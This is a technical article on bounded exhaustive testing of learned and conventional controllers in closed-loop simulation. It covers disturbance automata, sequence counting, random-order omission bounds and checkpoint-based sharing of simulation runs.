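# Bounded exhaustive testing of learned controllers in closed-loop simulation

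## Closed-loop testing and the meaning of "exhaustive within bounds"

Bounded exhaustive testing is a way of checking a controller by simulation. A controller is the part of a machine that decides how to act on the rest of it, such as the software that meters fuel to an engine or steers a car. The tester connects the controller to a simulator of the system it controls, lists a finite set of things that could go wrong, and fixes when they may happen and how long each run lasts. The tester then simulates every permitted combination. "Exhaustive" refers only to those combinations. Engineers developed the method for conventional control software, and all its founding results concern such software. It is of interest for learned controllers, which are usually trained neural networks, because the tester only has to be able to run the network, not understand it.

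### A pole on a cart

A pole hinged to a cart on a rail falls over unless a controller keeps it up by pushing the cart one way or the other. The cart and pole are the plant, the physical system that the controller steers, which is simulated here. *Simulator Semantics for System Level Formal Verification* (Mancini, Mari and colleagues, 2015) uses this plant as its running example, with conventional software computing the force from the pole's angle and the cart's position. A neural network that replaces this software is a learned controller, also called a policy, and the rest of the set-up can stay the same. The simulation is closed-loop because the force moves the cart, and the new position and angle become the network's next input.

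A disturbance is an input that the controller does not choose. Mancini and colleagues model irregularities in the rail as changes in the cart's weight, which is nominally 0.455 kg. A disturbance d is 0, 1 or 2, and the cart weighs d + 0.455 kg, so 0 means no disturbance and 2 makes the cart more than five times as heavy. A disturbance sequence has one entry for each time step. We assume that each entry sets the weight until the next one.

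The last part is the monitor, a component that checks during the run whether the requirement still holds. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a standard practice environment for learned policies, ends an episode when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from upright or the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, and those limits will do as a requirement. Mancini and colleagues print one short run in which the weight rises at 0.04 and again at 0.08 seconds, and the pole's angle in successive states is 0.057, 0.167 and 0.253 radians. The last of these is about 14.5 degrees, so a monitor with Gymnasium's limit would report a violation. (The limit comes from a different model of cart and pole, so this is no verdict on their controller.)

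Changes in weight can cause problems for learned policies. *React to Surprises* (2025) describes policies trained on a linearised cart and pole, on top of a conventional controller. The controller was designed for a 0.2 kg pole, but the actual pole could weigh from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. One policy, a recurrent network, coped with the nominal pole and a heavy one but was marginally unstable with a light one, so testing only heavier poles would have missed the instability.

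### Why single inputs are not enough

The easy way to test a network is an open-loop test, which feeds it recorded inputs one at a time and compares each output with the right answer. For the cart, this would be a table of angles and positions with the correct force beside each. But in use, the network's own actions determine its next inputs. If a push is slightly too weak, the pole leans slightly further than it should, and the network faces an observation that a better controller would never have produced. A closed-loop test scores a policy in the situations it got itself into, whereas an open-loop test uses situations an expert got into. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives this as the first structural reason why the two kinds of test disagree.

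In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared single-image tests with closed-loop tests on three neural networks that steer a car from camera images, using more than 700 simulated scenarios. The two kinds of test disagreed in 45.5% to 63.3% of scenarios. Large errors on single images always accompanied severe closed-loop violations, but many closed-loop violations occurred without any large single-image error. Steering errors of under 1 degree per image, for example, added up to a lane departure of more than 1.5 metres. The team also looked for conditions under which single-image testing could replace closed-loop testing, but found none that predicted agreement with a probability above 71%.

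*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies policies that imitate an expert in plants where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast. It proves that even here, in some cases, every smooth, deterministic imitator has an error in execution that exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The proof uses two plants, each with an expert that stabilises that plant but not the other. The learner has too little data to tell which plant it has, so if it copies the demonstrations closely, it must destabilise one of the two, and small errors then grow at every step.

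This is a worst case. Policies that commit to several actions at once can avoid it, and so can plain imitation if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's path. For plants that may be unstable, such as a pole balanced on its end, no choice of policy class helps, though well-spread data still can. The theorem also doesn't cover networks trained by trial and error in the simulator, since their training includes the consequences of their own mistakes.

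Open-loop scores have since improved. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between a newer, safety-aware open-loop score and closed-loop driving, though on only eight driving systems, and proposes that a "snowball effect" of small deviations may explain the remaining gap. But such a score is only shown to be useful for ranking systems against one another, and a tester cannot use a ranking to determine whether some sequence of events makes a particular controller fail.

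### The test problem

*System Level Formal Verification via Model Checking Driven Simulation* (Mancini, Mari and colleagues, 2013), from the same group at Sapienza University in Rome, defines the problem exactly, as a tuple (H, D, τ, h). H is the simulated system, which includes the plant, controller and monitor. D is the disturbance model, which determines the permitted disturbance sequences, in practice with a small automaton. The time quantum τ is the fixed interval between the times when disturbances may occur. The horizon h is the number of steps, so a run lasts τh.

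Two functions describe how H moves. The state immediately after disturbance d strikes state s, with no time passing, is jump(s, d). The state after a further time t without disturbance is flow(s, t). From the initial state s₀, a sequence δ = d₀, …, dₕ₋₁ then fixes the whole run:

sᵢ₊₁ = flow(jump(sᵢ, dᵢ), τ)

For the cart, jump changes the weight, and flow runs the network and the physics for one quantum. H must be deterministic so that the same sequence always gives the same run. Anything that looks random, such as a sensor fault, must enter as a disturbance.

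Let ψ(δ) be the monitor's output at the end of the run, where 1 means a violation. The answer is FAIL if some permitted δ has ψ(δ) = 1, and that δ is the counterexample. If ψ(δ) = 0 for every permitted δ, the answer is PASS.

The plant has infinitely many states, since an angle is a real number, but the number of possible runs is finite because the list of disturbances, the quantum and the horizon are all finite. Three weights and ten steps give only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, but Gymnasium's limit of 500 steps would give 3⁵⁰⁰, a 239-digit number and far too many to run. The disturbance model therefore has to exclude most sequences. It should also exclude those that no controller could survive, because a FAIL on one of them is not evidence of a fault in the controller under test. Melatti, a member of the group, points out in the lecture notes *System Level Formal Verification* that no one expects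 a controller to land an aeroplane safely in violent windshear.

The tester reads the monitor's output, ψ, only once, at the end of the run, so a monitor that reported only the current state could miss an earlier violation. For example, if the pole swings out to 13 degrees in the middle of the third step and the network then recovers it, the pole is within its limits at the end of every step and at the end of the run. Mancini and colleagues therefore require the monitor's output never to decrease. It is 0 as long as the requirement holds, and once it becomes 1 it stays there. Its value at time τh then shows whether a violation occurred at any point in the run. (Melatti's notes use 1 for "all well" and 0 for a violation, which makes no difference as long as the output cannot change back after a violation.) The monitor has to follow the run continuously, between the quanta as well as at them.

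A monitor can also check timing requirements. In the 2013 case study, the requirement was that a certain fuel variable never stay at 0 for more than one second. A requirement that something eventually happens needs a deadline, because each run is finite. For example, "the pole eventually comes to rest" has to become "the pole comes to rest within two seconds."

### Two sources

The term "bounded exhaustive testing" comes from software testing. *Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing* (Coppit, Yang and colleagues, 2005) defined it as automatically testing a program on all valid inputs up to specified size bounds. The technique is based on Daniel Jackson's small scope hypothesis that any given fault is likely to appear on some small input, so testing all small inputs should expose a high proportion of the faults. Tools for generating such inputs already existed. The one described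 in *Korat* (Boyapati, Khurshid and Marinov) generates every structurally different test case up to a given size.

In *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, Marinov, Andoni and colleagues tested the hypothesis by planting faults in working code. For a search tree, inputs up to size five were enough to execute every statement, but size six was needed to catch every planted fault that changed the program's behaviour. The 41,300 inputs for size seven took less than ten seconds to generate. Exhaustive sets of small inputs often did better than equally many random inputs drawn from a larger range. Coppit and colleagues then tested a bigger program, Galileo, which estimates the reliability of systems such as aircraft. They ran more than 250,000 inputs and found faults in the program, in its specification and in the reference program used to check its output.

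The other source is model checking, in which a program examines all possible behaviours of a finite-state model. In *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (1999), Biere, Cimatti and colleagues proposed looking only for counterexamples of a given length k. They translate the question into a logical formula that has a solution exactly when such a counterexample exists, and if there is none they raise k and try again. A search that stops at k misses any fault that needs k + 1 steps. For finite systems, *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) describes a completeness threshold, a length at which the search can stop because if no counterexample has been found by then, none exists. The threshold is often too large to reach in practice, and the argument for it depends on the number of states being finite. A plant with real-valued angles and speeds offers no such guarantee,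 so the tester has to choose the horizon.

The small scope hypothesis also does not automatically carry over. For a controller, "small" would mean few disturbances and a short run, and the evidence from search trees does not show that such tests expose most faults. A marginally unstable policy, like the one in *React to Surprises*, can let the pole drift for a long time before it passes any limit, so a short run would end without flagging a failure.

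In 2008, Lerda, Kapinski and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University took the first step towards physical systems. In *Model Checking In-The-Loop*, they connected a model checker for program code to Simulink, a widely used simulation tool. They explored the behaviours of a drone's supervisory controller up to a time limit and found a design error. When several behaviours began the same way, they simulated the shared part only once. For larger systems, they also tried skipping any state close to one already visited. This can find failures but cannot establish safety, because plant states that are close together may later diverge.

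In 2013, Mancini and colleagues in Rome enumerated disturbances and treated the controller as a black box, whereas the Carnegie Mellon tool had followed the steps of the controller's code. They tested the engine fuel controller that comes with Simulink, whose sensors could fail for a second at a time. With a quantum of 1 second and a horizon of 100, the disturbance model permitted 4,023,955 sequences. Running all of them on 64 simulators in parallel took about three days and nine hours, and the result was PASS. The group chose this case because they knew it would pass, and a PASS takes the most computation because it requires every run. The experiment is therefore evidence about how much computation exhaustive testing takes. It was not meant to find a fault, and the controller was conventional rather than learned.

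### Neighbouring methods

Random testing samples sequences instead of enumerating them, so its results are statistical. *CORE-RL* (2026) reports 10,000 episodes per configuration for learned policies under altered mass and friction. One policy driving a simulated car failed in 19.33% of episodes, which gave an upper bound of 20.25% on its failure probability. Unlike enumeration, sampling can handle an infinite set of possible sequences, but it often misses rare failures. If exactly one of the cart's 59,049 sequences makes the pole fall, 10,000 uniform random draws have about an 84% chance of missing it.

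Adaptive stress testing, which *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies to ships, searches for probable failures by treating the choice of disturbances as a learning problem. If the search finds no failure, one may still exist. Mathematical proof can cover a continuous region that no list of runs could exhaust. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) uses such a proof to cover a steering network at every strength of a visual disturbance, from none to full.

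### What a PASS rests on

A PASS is good evidence about the real cart only if the simulator is faithful and the disturbance model is complete. If the real rail has friction that the simulated one lacks, 59,049 passing runs don't show that the controller works on the real cart. If the disturbance model omits a knock from the side, none of the runs test the controller's response to one.

The third condition, exact restoration of states, is less obvious. Simulating each sequence from the beginning would waste most of the time on shared openings, so the method saves the simulation where sequences diverge and resumes from there. This is valid only if stopping and resuming doesn't change the result. In their 2015 definition of a system, Mancini and colleagues therefore required that running from t₁ to t₃ lead to the same state as running from t₁ to t₂ and continuing from there. They objected that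 existing correctness proofs relied on an intuitive notion of what a simulator does, which made it hard to check whether the time-saving shortcuts skipped behaviour that mattered. Exact restoration is easy to get wrong with a learned controller. If a network carries memory from one step to the next and the saved file omits that memory, the resumed run will differ from an uninterrupted one without producing an error message.

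## Describing and enumerating disturbance sequences

A set of four million disturbance sequences is too large to write out by hand, but the rules that define it usually fit on a few lines. Typical rules limit the number of faults in a given period, set a minimum gap between faults or give each fault a deadline for repair. Mancini and colleagues write such rules as a small automaton, the disturbance generator, and a program then lists every sequence that obeys them. This step does not depend on the controller, so a tester can prepare the list before the controller exists and reuse it for every later version. The procedure is therefore the same for a conventional program and for a neural network, including one that engineers have retrained after a failure. The Rome group's own case studies, however, all concern conventional controllers.

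### Guards and accepting states

The automaton is always in one of finitely many states, and the state records whatever about the past still matters, such as the number of faults so far. Formally, it is a tuple (Z, d, dist, adm, Z_I, Z_F):

- Z is the set of states. Z_I contains the possible starting states and Z_F the accepting states.
- The whole numbers from 0 to d stand for the disturbances, with 0 for "no disturbance".
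- adm(z, e) is the guard. It is 1 if disturbance e may occur in state z, and 0 otherwise.
- dist(z, e) is the state that follows.

The disturbance model permits a sequence if every entry passes the guard of the state in which it occurs and the last entry leaves the automaton in an accepting state.

Guards control which disturbances may occur next, while accepting states impose conditions on the whole sequence. In one example from Mancini and colleagues, a disturbance A may occur at most three times, and never immediately after a disturbance B. The guard blocks A whenever the last entry was B, and the accepting states are those in which A has occurred at most three times. A guard could also enforce the limit of three by blocking a fourth A. This would save work, because with accepting states alone, the program would extend a sequence with four As to the horizon before rejecting it.

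Accepting states are more useful for requirements that may still be unmet when the run ends. If a repair must follow each fault within one second, a guard can allow only the repair at the next step. But a sequence that ends right after a fault violates no guard, so rejecting it requires an accepting state, unless the automaton also counts the steps.

Two disturbances that occur at the same moment count as a single entry with its own number. Three sensors need three fault entries if only one can fail at a time, but seven if they can fail in any combination.

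### Depth-first search

Mancini, Mari and colleagues (2015) give a small example in *Anytime System Level Verification via Parallel Random Exhaustive Hardware In the Loop*. There is one kind of fault, at least five seconds must separate two faults, the time quantum is one second, and the horizon is six steps. Each sequence is a string of six binary digits, with 1 for a fault. The rules permit eight of the 64 possible strings: the one with no fault, the six with one fault, and 100001.

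A depth-first search finds the strings by extending the current string with the smallest untried digit that the guard allows. When the string reaches six digits, the search records it if the state is accepting, then backs up to the last position with an untried digit. It finds 000000 first, then 000001, then 000010. When the guard blocks a digit, the search skips every string with that prefix, so rejecting 11 rules out sixteen strings. The search lists eight strings and abandons fourteen prefixes. It lists the strings in dictionary order, which puts those with a long shared prefix next to one another.

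Such an automaton is easy to get slightly wrong. The pseudocode printed with this example enforces the gap with a counter that restarts at 4 after a fault and drops by one at each step. As written, it accepts a second fault four seconds after the first and permits ten strings, whereas the printed list has eight. Restarting the counter at 5 gives the right list. The error is harmless in an illustration, but an automaton that was too strict by one step would silently remove sequences from a real campaign, and a PASS would look the same as one from the full set. Counting the permitted sequences by a second method is a simple safeguard.

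### Counting the fuel-control sequences

For the 2013 fuel-control experiment, the second method can be a formula. The engine model has four sensors. Plasma Lab, a statistical testing tool that uses the same model as an example, lists them as throttle, speed, oxygen and pressure. In the disturbance model of Mancini and colleagues, three sensors can fail, at most one fault occurs per second, and each fault lasts one second, which is one time quantum. Their paper reports 448,105 sequences at a horizon of 50 and 4,023,955 at a horizon of 100.

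Those rules alone would permit vastly more. The paper mentions no limit on the total number of faults, but the counts imply a limit of three, because the following formula reproduces them exactly:

N(h) = Σ 3ᵏ · C(h − k, k), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, 3

Here k is the number of faults, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Each fault takes two steps, one for the fault and one for the repair. A run with k faults therefore consists of k two-step blocks and h − 2k quiet steps, which makes h − k items in a row. There are C(h − k, k) ways to choose which of these items are the blocks, and three possible sensors for each block. The formula also matches the paper's four other counts, for horizons of 60, 70, 80 and 90, so the inferred limit is unlikely to fit by coincidence.

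| Faults in the run | Sequences at horizon 50 | Sequences at horizon 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 147 | 297 |
| 2 | 10,152 | 42,777 |
| 3 | 437,805 | 3,980,880 |
| Total | 448,105 | 4,023,955 |
| 4 (not permitted) | 13,217,985 | 269,078,760 |

The counts also show that "repaired after one second" means that faults cannot fall in adjacent steps and that each repair must fall within the run, which rules out a fault in the last step. At a horizon of 100, there would be 4,410,751 sequences if up to three faults could fall in any steps, and 4,150,552 if they only had to avoid adjacent steps. Neither matches the published number. Excluding faults in the last step loses little, because the requirement allows the fuel variable to stay at 0 for up to one second, so a fault in the last second could not by itself violate it.

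A seven-state automaton can generate this set. Each state records the number of faults so far, from 0 to 3, and whether a repair is pending. This gives seven states rather than eight because a repair cannot be pending before a fault has occurred. The guard allows a fault only if no repair is pending and fewer than three faults have occurred, and the accepting states are the four with no repair pending. The group's program took about 29 minutes to write out the sequences in full, producing a 3.5 GB file.

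With four possible entries at each of 100 steps, there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, unconstrained sequences. Requiring a repair after every fault reduces the count to about 10³⁶, which is still too many to enumerate. Allowing at most three faults makes enumeration feasible. The count then grows roughly with the cube of the horizon instead of exponentially, so doubling the horizon from 50 to 100 steps multiplies the count by nine.

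The limit cannot be raised far, though, because permitting a fourth fault adds 3⁴ · C(96, 4) = 269,078,760 sequences and makes the list 68 times as long. At the speed of the 2013 experiment, simulating the longer list would take more than seven months instead of three and a half days. A rule that the paper never states therefore made the experiment feasible. Counting sequences does not show whether an engine could really suffer four sensor faults in 100 seconds.

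### The scenario generator

Storing every sequence in a file is practical for four million sequences but not for 10³⁰. In *Any-horizon uniform random sampling and enumeration of constrained scenarios*, Mancini, Melatti and Tronci (2021) replaced the file with a scenario generator, a data structure that can produce any sequence from its number in the list.

The tester writes each constraint as a separate small automaton. The paper calls these automata monitors, but "constraint monitor" is a safer name because they check the disturbances, while the monitor in a simulation checks the plant. A constraint monitor has no accepting states, and it has no next state for an entry that would break the constraint. To combine two constraints, the program runs both automata side by side and allows an entry only if both have a next state for it.

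Combined constraints can lead to dead ends. In the 2021 version of the fuel-control example, any of the four sensors can fail, but only one may be faulty at a time. A throttle fault lasts 3 to 5 steps and a pressure fault 13 to 17. One optional constraint requires a speed fault 9 to 11 steps after every throttle fault. Suppose the throttle sensor fails at step 0 and recovers at step 4, and the pressure sensor fails at step 5. This sequence breaks no constraint so far, but the pressure sensor cannot recover before step 18 and the speed sensor must fail by step 11, so any continuation will break one.

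The program removes dead ends before it generates any sequences. It first marks every combined state as safe, then repeatedly unmarks each state from which no permitted entry leads to a marked state, until nothing changes. It then deletes all transitions into unmarked states. The remaining openings are exactly those that can continue forever. In the fuel-control case, a program that skipped this step and built sequences one random entry at a time would have to discard up to 91% of them.

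Next, the program counts. Let ext(x, k) be the number of ways to continue from state x for k more steps:

ext(x, 0) = 1

ext(x, k) = Σ ext(next(x, u), k − 1), summed over the entries u allowed in x

The total number of sequences is ext(x₀, h), where x₀ is the starting state. The same table of counts is enough to find the sequence at any given position in the enumeration without going through the ones before it.

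A program can find sequence number 4,000,000 among the 4,023,955 fuel-control sequences of 2013, numbered from 0 in dictionary order, without producing any other sequence. Of these sequences, 3,899,959 begin with a quiet step, and for each of the three sensors, 41,332 begin with a fault in that sensor. The quiet sequences come first, so the program subtracts 3,899,959 from 4,000,000, which leaves 100,041. It then subtracts 41,332 for each of the first two sensors, which leaves 17,377. This is less than 41,332, so the sequence begins with a fault in the third sensor. The program repeats the procedure with 17,377 at the next step, and after 100 steps it has the whole sequence.

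Unlike in 2013, the scenario generator requires only that a sequence could continue, so it permits a fault in the last step and would count 4,150,552 sequences under the old rules. Keeping the old convention, as the example does, requires ext(x, 0) = 0 wherever a repair is pending.

Constraints on unrelated disturbances do not need to be combined. If one part of the disturbance model permits m sequences and an independent part permits n, together they permit m × n. Dividing a combined sequence's index by n gives its index in the first part as the quotient and its index in the second as the remainder. This is especially useful for the Apollo 11 lunar module autopilot, another of the group's case studies, where each step has 1,769,472 possible entries, mostly because any of sixteen jets may drop out. The autopilot's slowest generator took 14 minutes to compute, less time than it takes to simulate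 50 runs.

Some constraint monitors describe the plant's surroundings, such as how long a sensor takes to recover. Others, like the rule that a speed fault follows every throttle fault, only select sequences that the tester finds interesting or wants to run first. The program treats both kinds alike, but a PASS on a selection covers only the selected sequences. *Optimising Highly-Parallel Simulation-Based Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Mancini, Melatti and Tronci, 2023) reports 195,869,671 sequences in the fuel-control set at a horizon of 100, and explains that the constraints were chosen partly to keep such numbers under control. Exhaustive testing in this case means running every sequence in a set whose size was limited partly to suit the available computers.

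### Random order

A campaign may run for weeks, and the tester will want to know what can be inferred from the passes so far. If the runs follow dictionary order, the tester can infer nothing about the remaining sequences. Mancini and colleagues imagine an adversary who knows the order and makes the last sequence the one that fails, so they shuffle the list. With a scenario generator, the tester can instead shuffle the sequences' index numbers and generate each sequence when its turn comes.

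The 2023 paper goes further and claims that a fixed order allows no partial conclusion about the absence of failures, which is a little too strong. A tester who ran the 2013 sequences in order of their number of faults would have a complete PASS for up to two faults after 43,075 runs, about 1% of the list. That result would be definite for a smaller disturbance model, but it would not cover the sequences with three faults, which make up the other 99%.

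Shuffling gives a bound that covers the whole list. Suppose that exactly one of n sequences fails. In a uniformly random order it is equally likely to be in any of the n positions, so the chance that it is not among the first j is (n − j)/n, or 1 − j/n. Now suppose that b sequences fail. The first j runs all pass only if all b failing sequences lie among the last n − j positions, and the chance of that is

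C(n − j, b) / C(n, b) ≤ (1 − j/n)ᵇ

The inequality holds because the left side is a product of b factors, (n − j)/n, (n − j − 1)/(n − 1) and so on, and none is larger than the first. Halfway through the list, the chance of having missed every failure is 50% if one sequence fails and less than 0.1% if ten do. A single failing sequence is the worst case, and with none there is no failure to miss, so 1 − j/n is a valid bound even though the tester does not know b. Mancini and colleagues call the chance of having missed every failure the omission probability.

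This number is the chance, calculated before testing starts, that the first j runs will all pass and a failing sequence will remain. The shuffle is the only source of randomness. The number is not the chance that this controller has a fault given that j runs have passed, which also depends on how likely a fault was before testing. For example, a tester might start out believing there is a 99% chance that exactly one sequence fails and a 1% chance that none do. After nine tenths of the list has passed, the bound is 10%, but the tester should still be about 91% sure that one sequence fails.

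Mancini and colleagues blur this distinction in 2023 when they suggest stopping once the residual probability of an error is low enough. The bound supports a claim about the testing procedure: a tester who always stops after nine tenths of the sequences will pass a faulty controller at most one time in ten. It doesn't measure how often the controller would fail in use, because every sequence has equal weight, however rarely its faults would occur together in a real engine.

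When several simulators share the work, each takes a slice of the list and shuffles it separately. A single failing sequence could be in any slice, so the bound has to allow for the one with the smallest fraction completed. If simulator i has finished jᵢ of its nᵢ sequences, the omission probability is at most 1 minus the smallest jᵢ/nᵢ. This bound can be very conservative. If 63 of 64 simulators have finished and the last has done a tenth of its slice, more than 98% of all runs are complete, but the bound is still 90%.

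The bound is so high because the program cuts the slices from the ordered list, so an adversary could place the failing sequence in the slowest slice. Shuffling the whole list before slicing it would bring the bound back to the unfinished share of all runs, as long as the simulators' speeds do not depend on the shuffle. But it would scatter sequences with shared openings over different machines, which would then have to simulate the same openings more than once.

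Testing in random order also reduces the expected number of runs needed to find a failure in the worst case. Mancini, Mari and colleagues (2017), in *On Minimising the Maximum Expected Verification Time*, treat testing as a game in which the tester chooses an order and an adversary then chooses the failing sequence. If the order is fixed, the adversary can choose the last of the n sequences and force the tester to run them all. A uniformly random order reduces the expected number of runs to (n + 1)/2 whichever sequence the adversary chooses, which is 2,011,978 for the fuel controller. No strategy can guarantee a lower expected number, because an adversary who picks the failing sequence at random achieves the same average against any order.

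The saving matters because repairing a failure can introduce new faults, so engineers have to run every sequence again after a repair, and the passes before the failure are wasted. This applies at least as much to a neural network, since retraining can change its behaviour anywhere. Preparing the order takes almost no time compared with simulation. For the fuel controller, generating a sequence took 0.45 milliseconds on average and simulating it 16.8 seconds.

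### Sampling instead of enumerating

Statistical model checking is random testing that stops when the results support a conclusion at a chosen level of confidence. If a share p of all sequences fails, the chance that j independent draws all pass is (1 − p)ʲ, or about e^(−pj). This drops to 5% when pj is about 3. After j draws with no failures, the tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failing share is below about 3/j.

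*CORE-RL* used 10,000 runs for each configuration of its learned policies. For that many runs, the limit is 0.03%. The limit does not depend on the size of the full set, but 0.03% of the 2013 fuel-control list is about 1,200 sequences, and any one of them would be a counterexample.

The same 10,000 runs, taken in random order from that list without repeats, leave the bound on the omission probability at 99.75%. This is consistent with the statistical bound because the omission bound allows for a single failing sequence, while the statistical bound only excludes a large number of them. The formula for b failing sequences yields both bounds. It gives the omission bound when b = 1, and it falls to 5% when b reaches about 3n/j, which is a share of 3/j of the list. A shuffled exhaustive campaign therefore provides the statistical guarantee before it finishes, without extra runs.

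If the tester can keep running simulations, avoiding repeats makes missing a failure much less likely. Independent draws sometimes pick the same sequence twice, so after 4,023,955 of them there is still a 37% chance of having missed a single failing sequence, and it takes about 12 million to reduce that to 5%. A shuffled list reaches 5% after 3.8 million runs, and after about 200,000 more the tester knows for certain whether any sequence fails.

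How the sample is drawn matters too. Choosing a random number and looking up the sequence gives every sequence the same chance. Choosing each entry at random as the run proceeds does not, although *Uniform Sampling for Timed Automata* describes this as the usual practice in statistical model checking. Under the 2013 fuel-control rules, 97% of all sequences have no fault in the first second. A program that picked evenly among the four possible entries would put a fault there 75% of the time, and on average it would reach its third and last fault by the sixth second. It would hardly ever test what a fault does late in a run. (If the real probabilities of the faults are known, a tester can draw according to those instead, and the result is then an estimate of how often the controller would fail in use.)

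*Scaling up statistical model checking of cyber-physical systems* (Picchiami, Parmentier and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the paper on the 2013 method, reports that simulating every plausible sequence is rarely possible in practice. It describes a sampling method that applies two stopping rules at once, each of which decides during sampling whether the results suffice. The method needs up to 78% fewer runs than sampling with a single rule. For the fuel controller, a tester might have to switch to sampling once a fourth fault is permitted, because the list then grows to 273,102,715 sequences. Ten thousand passes would still limit the failing share to 0.03%, but that share could now include up to about 82,000 sequences.

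## Saving and restoring states to avoid repeated simulation

Many disturbance sequences in a campaign begin the same way, so saving states lets the simulator run each shared opening only once. The speedup depends on how often and how late the sequences branch. The Rome group measured it only with conventional controllers.

Suppose that every step allows b disturbances, with no further rules, and that the horizon is h. There are bʰ sequences, and running each one from the start costs h·bʰ steps. But the sequences have only bⁱ different openings of length i, and each of these takes one step more than the opening it extends. Simulating every opening once therefore costs

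b + b² + … + bʰ = b(bʰ − 1)/(b − 1)

steps. The ratio of the two costs approaches h(b − 1)/b as bʰ grows, so four choices at each of 100 steps would give a 75-fold saving. The saving can never exceed h, because every sequence has at least one step, its last, that it shares with no other. Sharing also leaves the number of sequences at bʰ, so it does not stop the exponential growth.

### Eight sequences in 14 steps

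Two possible entries at each of three steps give eight sequences. Simulating each sequence separately takes 24 steps, while simulating each shared opening only once takes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. The table lists every command for the 14-step version. Each checkpoint is named after the entries that led to it, "start" is the initial state, and run(1) applies disturbance 1 and simulates one time quantum.

| Sequence | Commands | Steps |
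|---|---|---|
| 000 | store(start), run(0), store(0), run(0), store(00), run(0), output | 3 |
| 001 | load(00), free(00), run(1), output | 1 |
| 010 | load(0), run(1), store(01), run(0), output | 2 |
| 011 | load(01), free(01), free(0), run(1), output | 1 |
| 100 | load(start), run(1), store(1), run(0), store(10), run(0), output | 3 |
| 101 | load(10), free(10), run(1), output | 1 |
| 110 | load(1), run(1), store(11), run(0), output | 2 |
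| 111 | load(11), free(11), free(1), free(start), run(1), output | 1 |

The number of run commands falls much less than the number of steps. In a separate run, one command can cover several steps with the same entry, so the 24 steps need only 16 run commands. The shared version needs 14, because it must stop at every state it saves, and it adds seven stores and seven frees. If each command has a fixed overhead, the proportion of time saved will be smaller than the proportion of steps saved.

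### What the commands do

Mancini and colleagues defined these commands precisely in 2013. In their model, a simulator has a current state s and a memory of labelled checkpoints. It also keeps, with each state, a record of the disturbances and durations that led there from the start. This record is needed only for the proofs.

- load(λ) makes the checkpoint labelled λ the current state.
- store(λ) copies the current state into memory under the label λ.
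- free(λ) deletes that checkpoint.
- run(d, t) applies disturbance d and advances the simulation by t, so the new state is flow(jump(s, d), t).
- output reads the monitor and changes nothing. (The group added this command later.)

Some commands cause errors, such as loading a checkpoint that does not exist or storing one under a label already in use. An error puts the simulator into a dead state that no command can leave. A simulation campaign is executable if it never reaches this state. The campaign's length is the sum of the times t in its run commands, so the other four commands add nothing to it.

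In the 2023 version by Mancini and colleagues, run holds the input d constant for the whole time t instead of applying it once at the start. This suits inputs such as a supply voltage, and the rest of the method stays the same.

Ordinary simulation tools can also save and restore states. The Functional Mock-up Interface, a standard for exchanging simulation models, includes two functions for this. According to Modelica's *fmi profiles*, fmi2GetFMUState saves a model's state and fmi2SetFMUState returns to it during a run. Not every model supports these functions. The robotics simulator Genesis World can keep a checkpoint in memory or write it to disk. According to Genesis World's *Checkpoints and simulation state*, the in-memory checkpoint is fast and is the basis for resets between episodes in reinforcement learning.

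Testers of learned systems already save and restore states for other purposes. *SimPT* (2026) describes a system that saves simulator states while a robot policy, a network that acts on images and instructions, attempts a task. If the attempt fails, the system restores the most advanced state from which a conventional program can finish the task, and keeps the result as training data. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) is closer to the method here. It tests language-model agents in conversations with a simulated user, saving the whole system just before the user replies and branching from there into different replies. Neither paper enumerates every permitted sequence.

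### From a sorted list to a campaign

The 2023 algorithm begins by sorting the sequences into dictionary order. A scenario generator already produces them in that order, but recorded sequences must be sorted, which can take longer than the rest of the preparation. In *Simulation Based Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Nazaria (2018) prepared a campaign for the lunar module autopilot from 4 terabytes of sequences, and sorting took about 12 of the 14 hours of preparation.

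Sorting also puts duplicate sequences next to each other, so the program can drop them. From a 5-terabyte collection of 4.17 billion sequences, Nazaria obtained a campaign with 580 times fewer steps than separate runs. Sharing openings can reduce the steps by at most a factor of 150, the length of the horizon, so removing duplicates must account for part of the reduction. The campaign had about 1.08 billion steps and therefore at most that many distinct sequences, which means at least 74% of the collection was repeats.

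Next, the program divides the sorted list into equal slices, one for each simulator. An opening that appears in more than one slice has to run once in each.

For each slice, the program builds a tree of longest shared prefixes. A prefix belongs in the tree if at least two sequences agree up to that point and differ in the next entry. In the example with eight sequences, the tree has seven nodes: start, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Because the list is sorted, the program only has to compare each sequence with the one before it, and their longest shared prefix is the only possible new node. Each node also stores the number of sequences that still have to pass through it.

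The tree can be much smaller than the set of all openings. In the 2013 fuel-control experiment, a sequence could continue from a node with no fault or with a fault in one of three sensors, so the tree branched four ways. Such a tree has about a third as many nodes as sequences, and Mancini and colleagues report 20,959 nodes for a slice of 62,874 sequences.

The program then goes through the slice in whatever order the tester has chosen, which may be random, and writes commands for each sequence:

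1. Load the deepest available checkpoint on the sequence's path.
2. Reduce the count of every node on that path by one, and free any checkpoint whose count is now zero.
3. Run the remaining entries, combining neighbouring steps with the same input, and stop to store any state that a later sequence can use.
4. Read the monitor's output.

The first sequence has no saved state to load, so it begins at the initial state. Later sequences may also need the initial state, but the printed pseudocode never stores it, so it has to be in memory from the start. This assumption is explicit in Nazaria's version.

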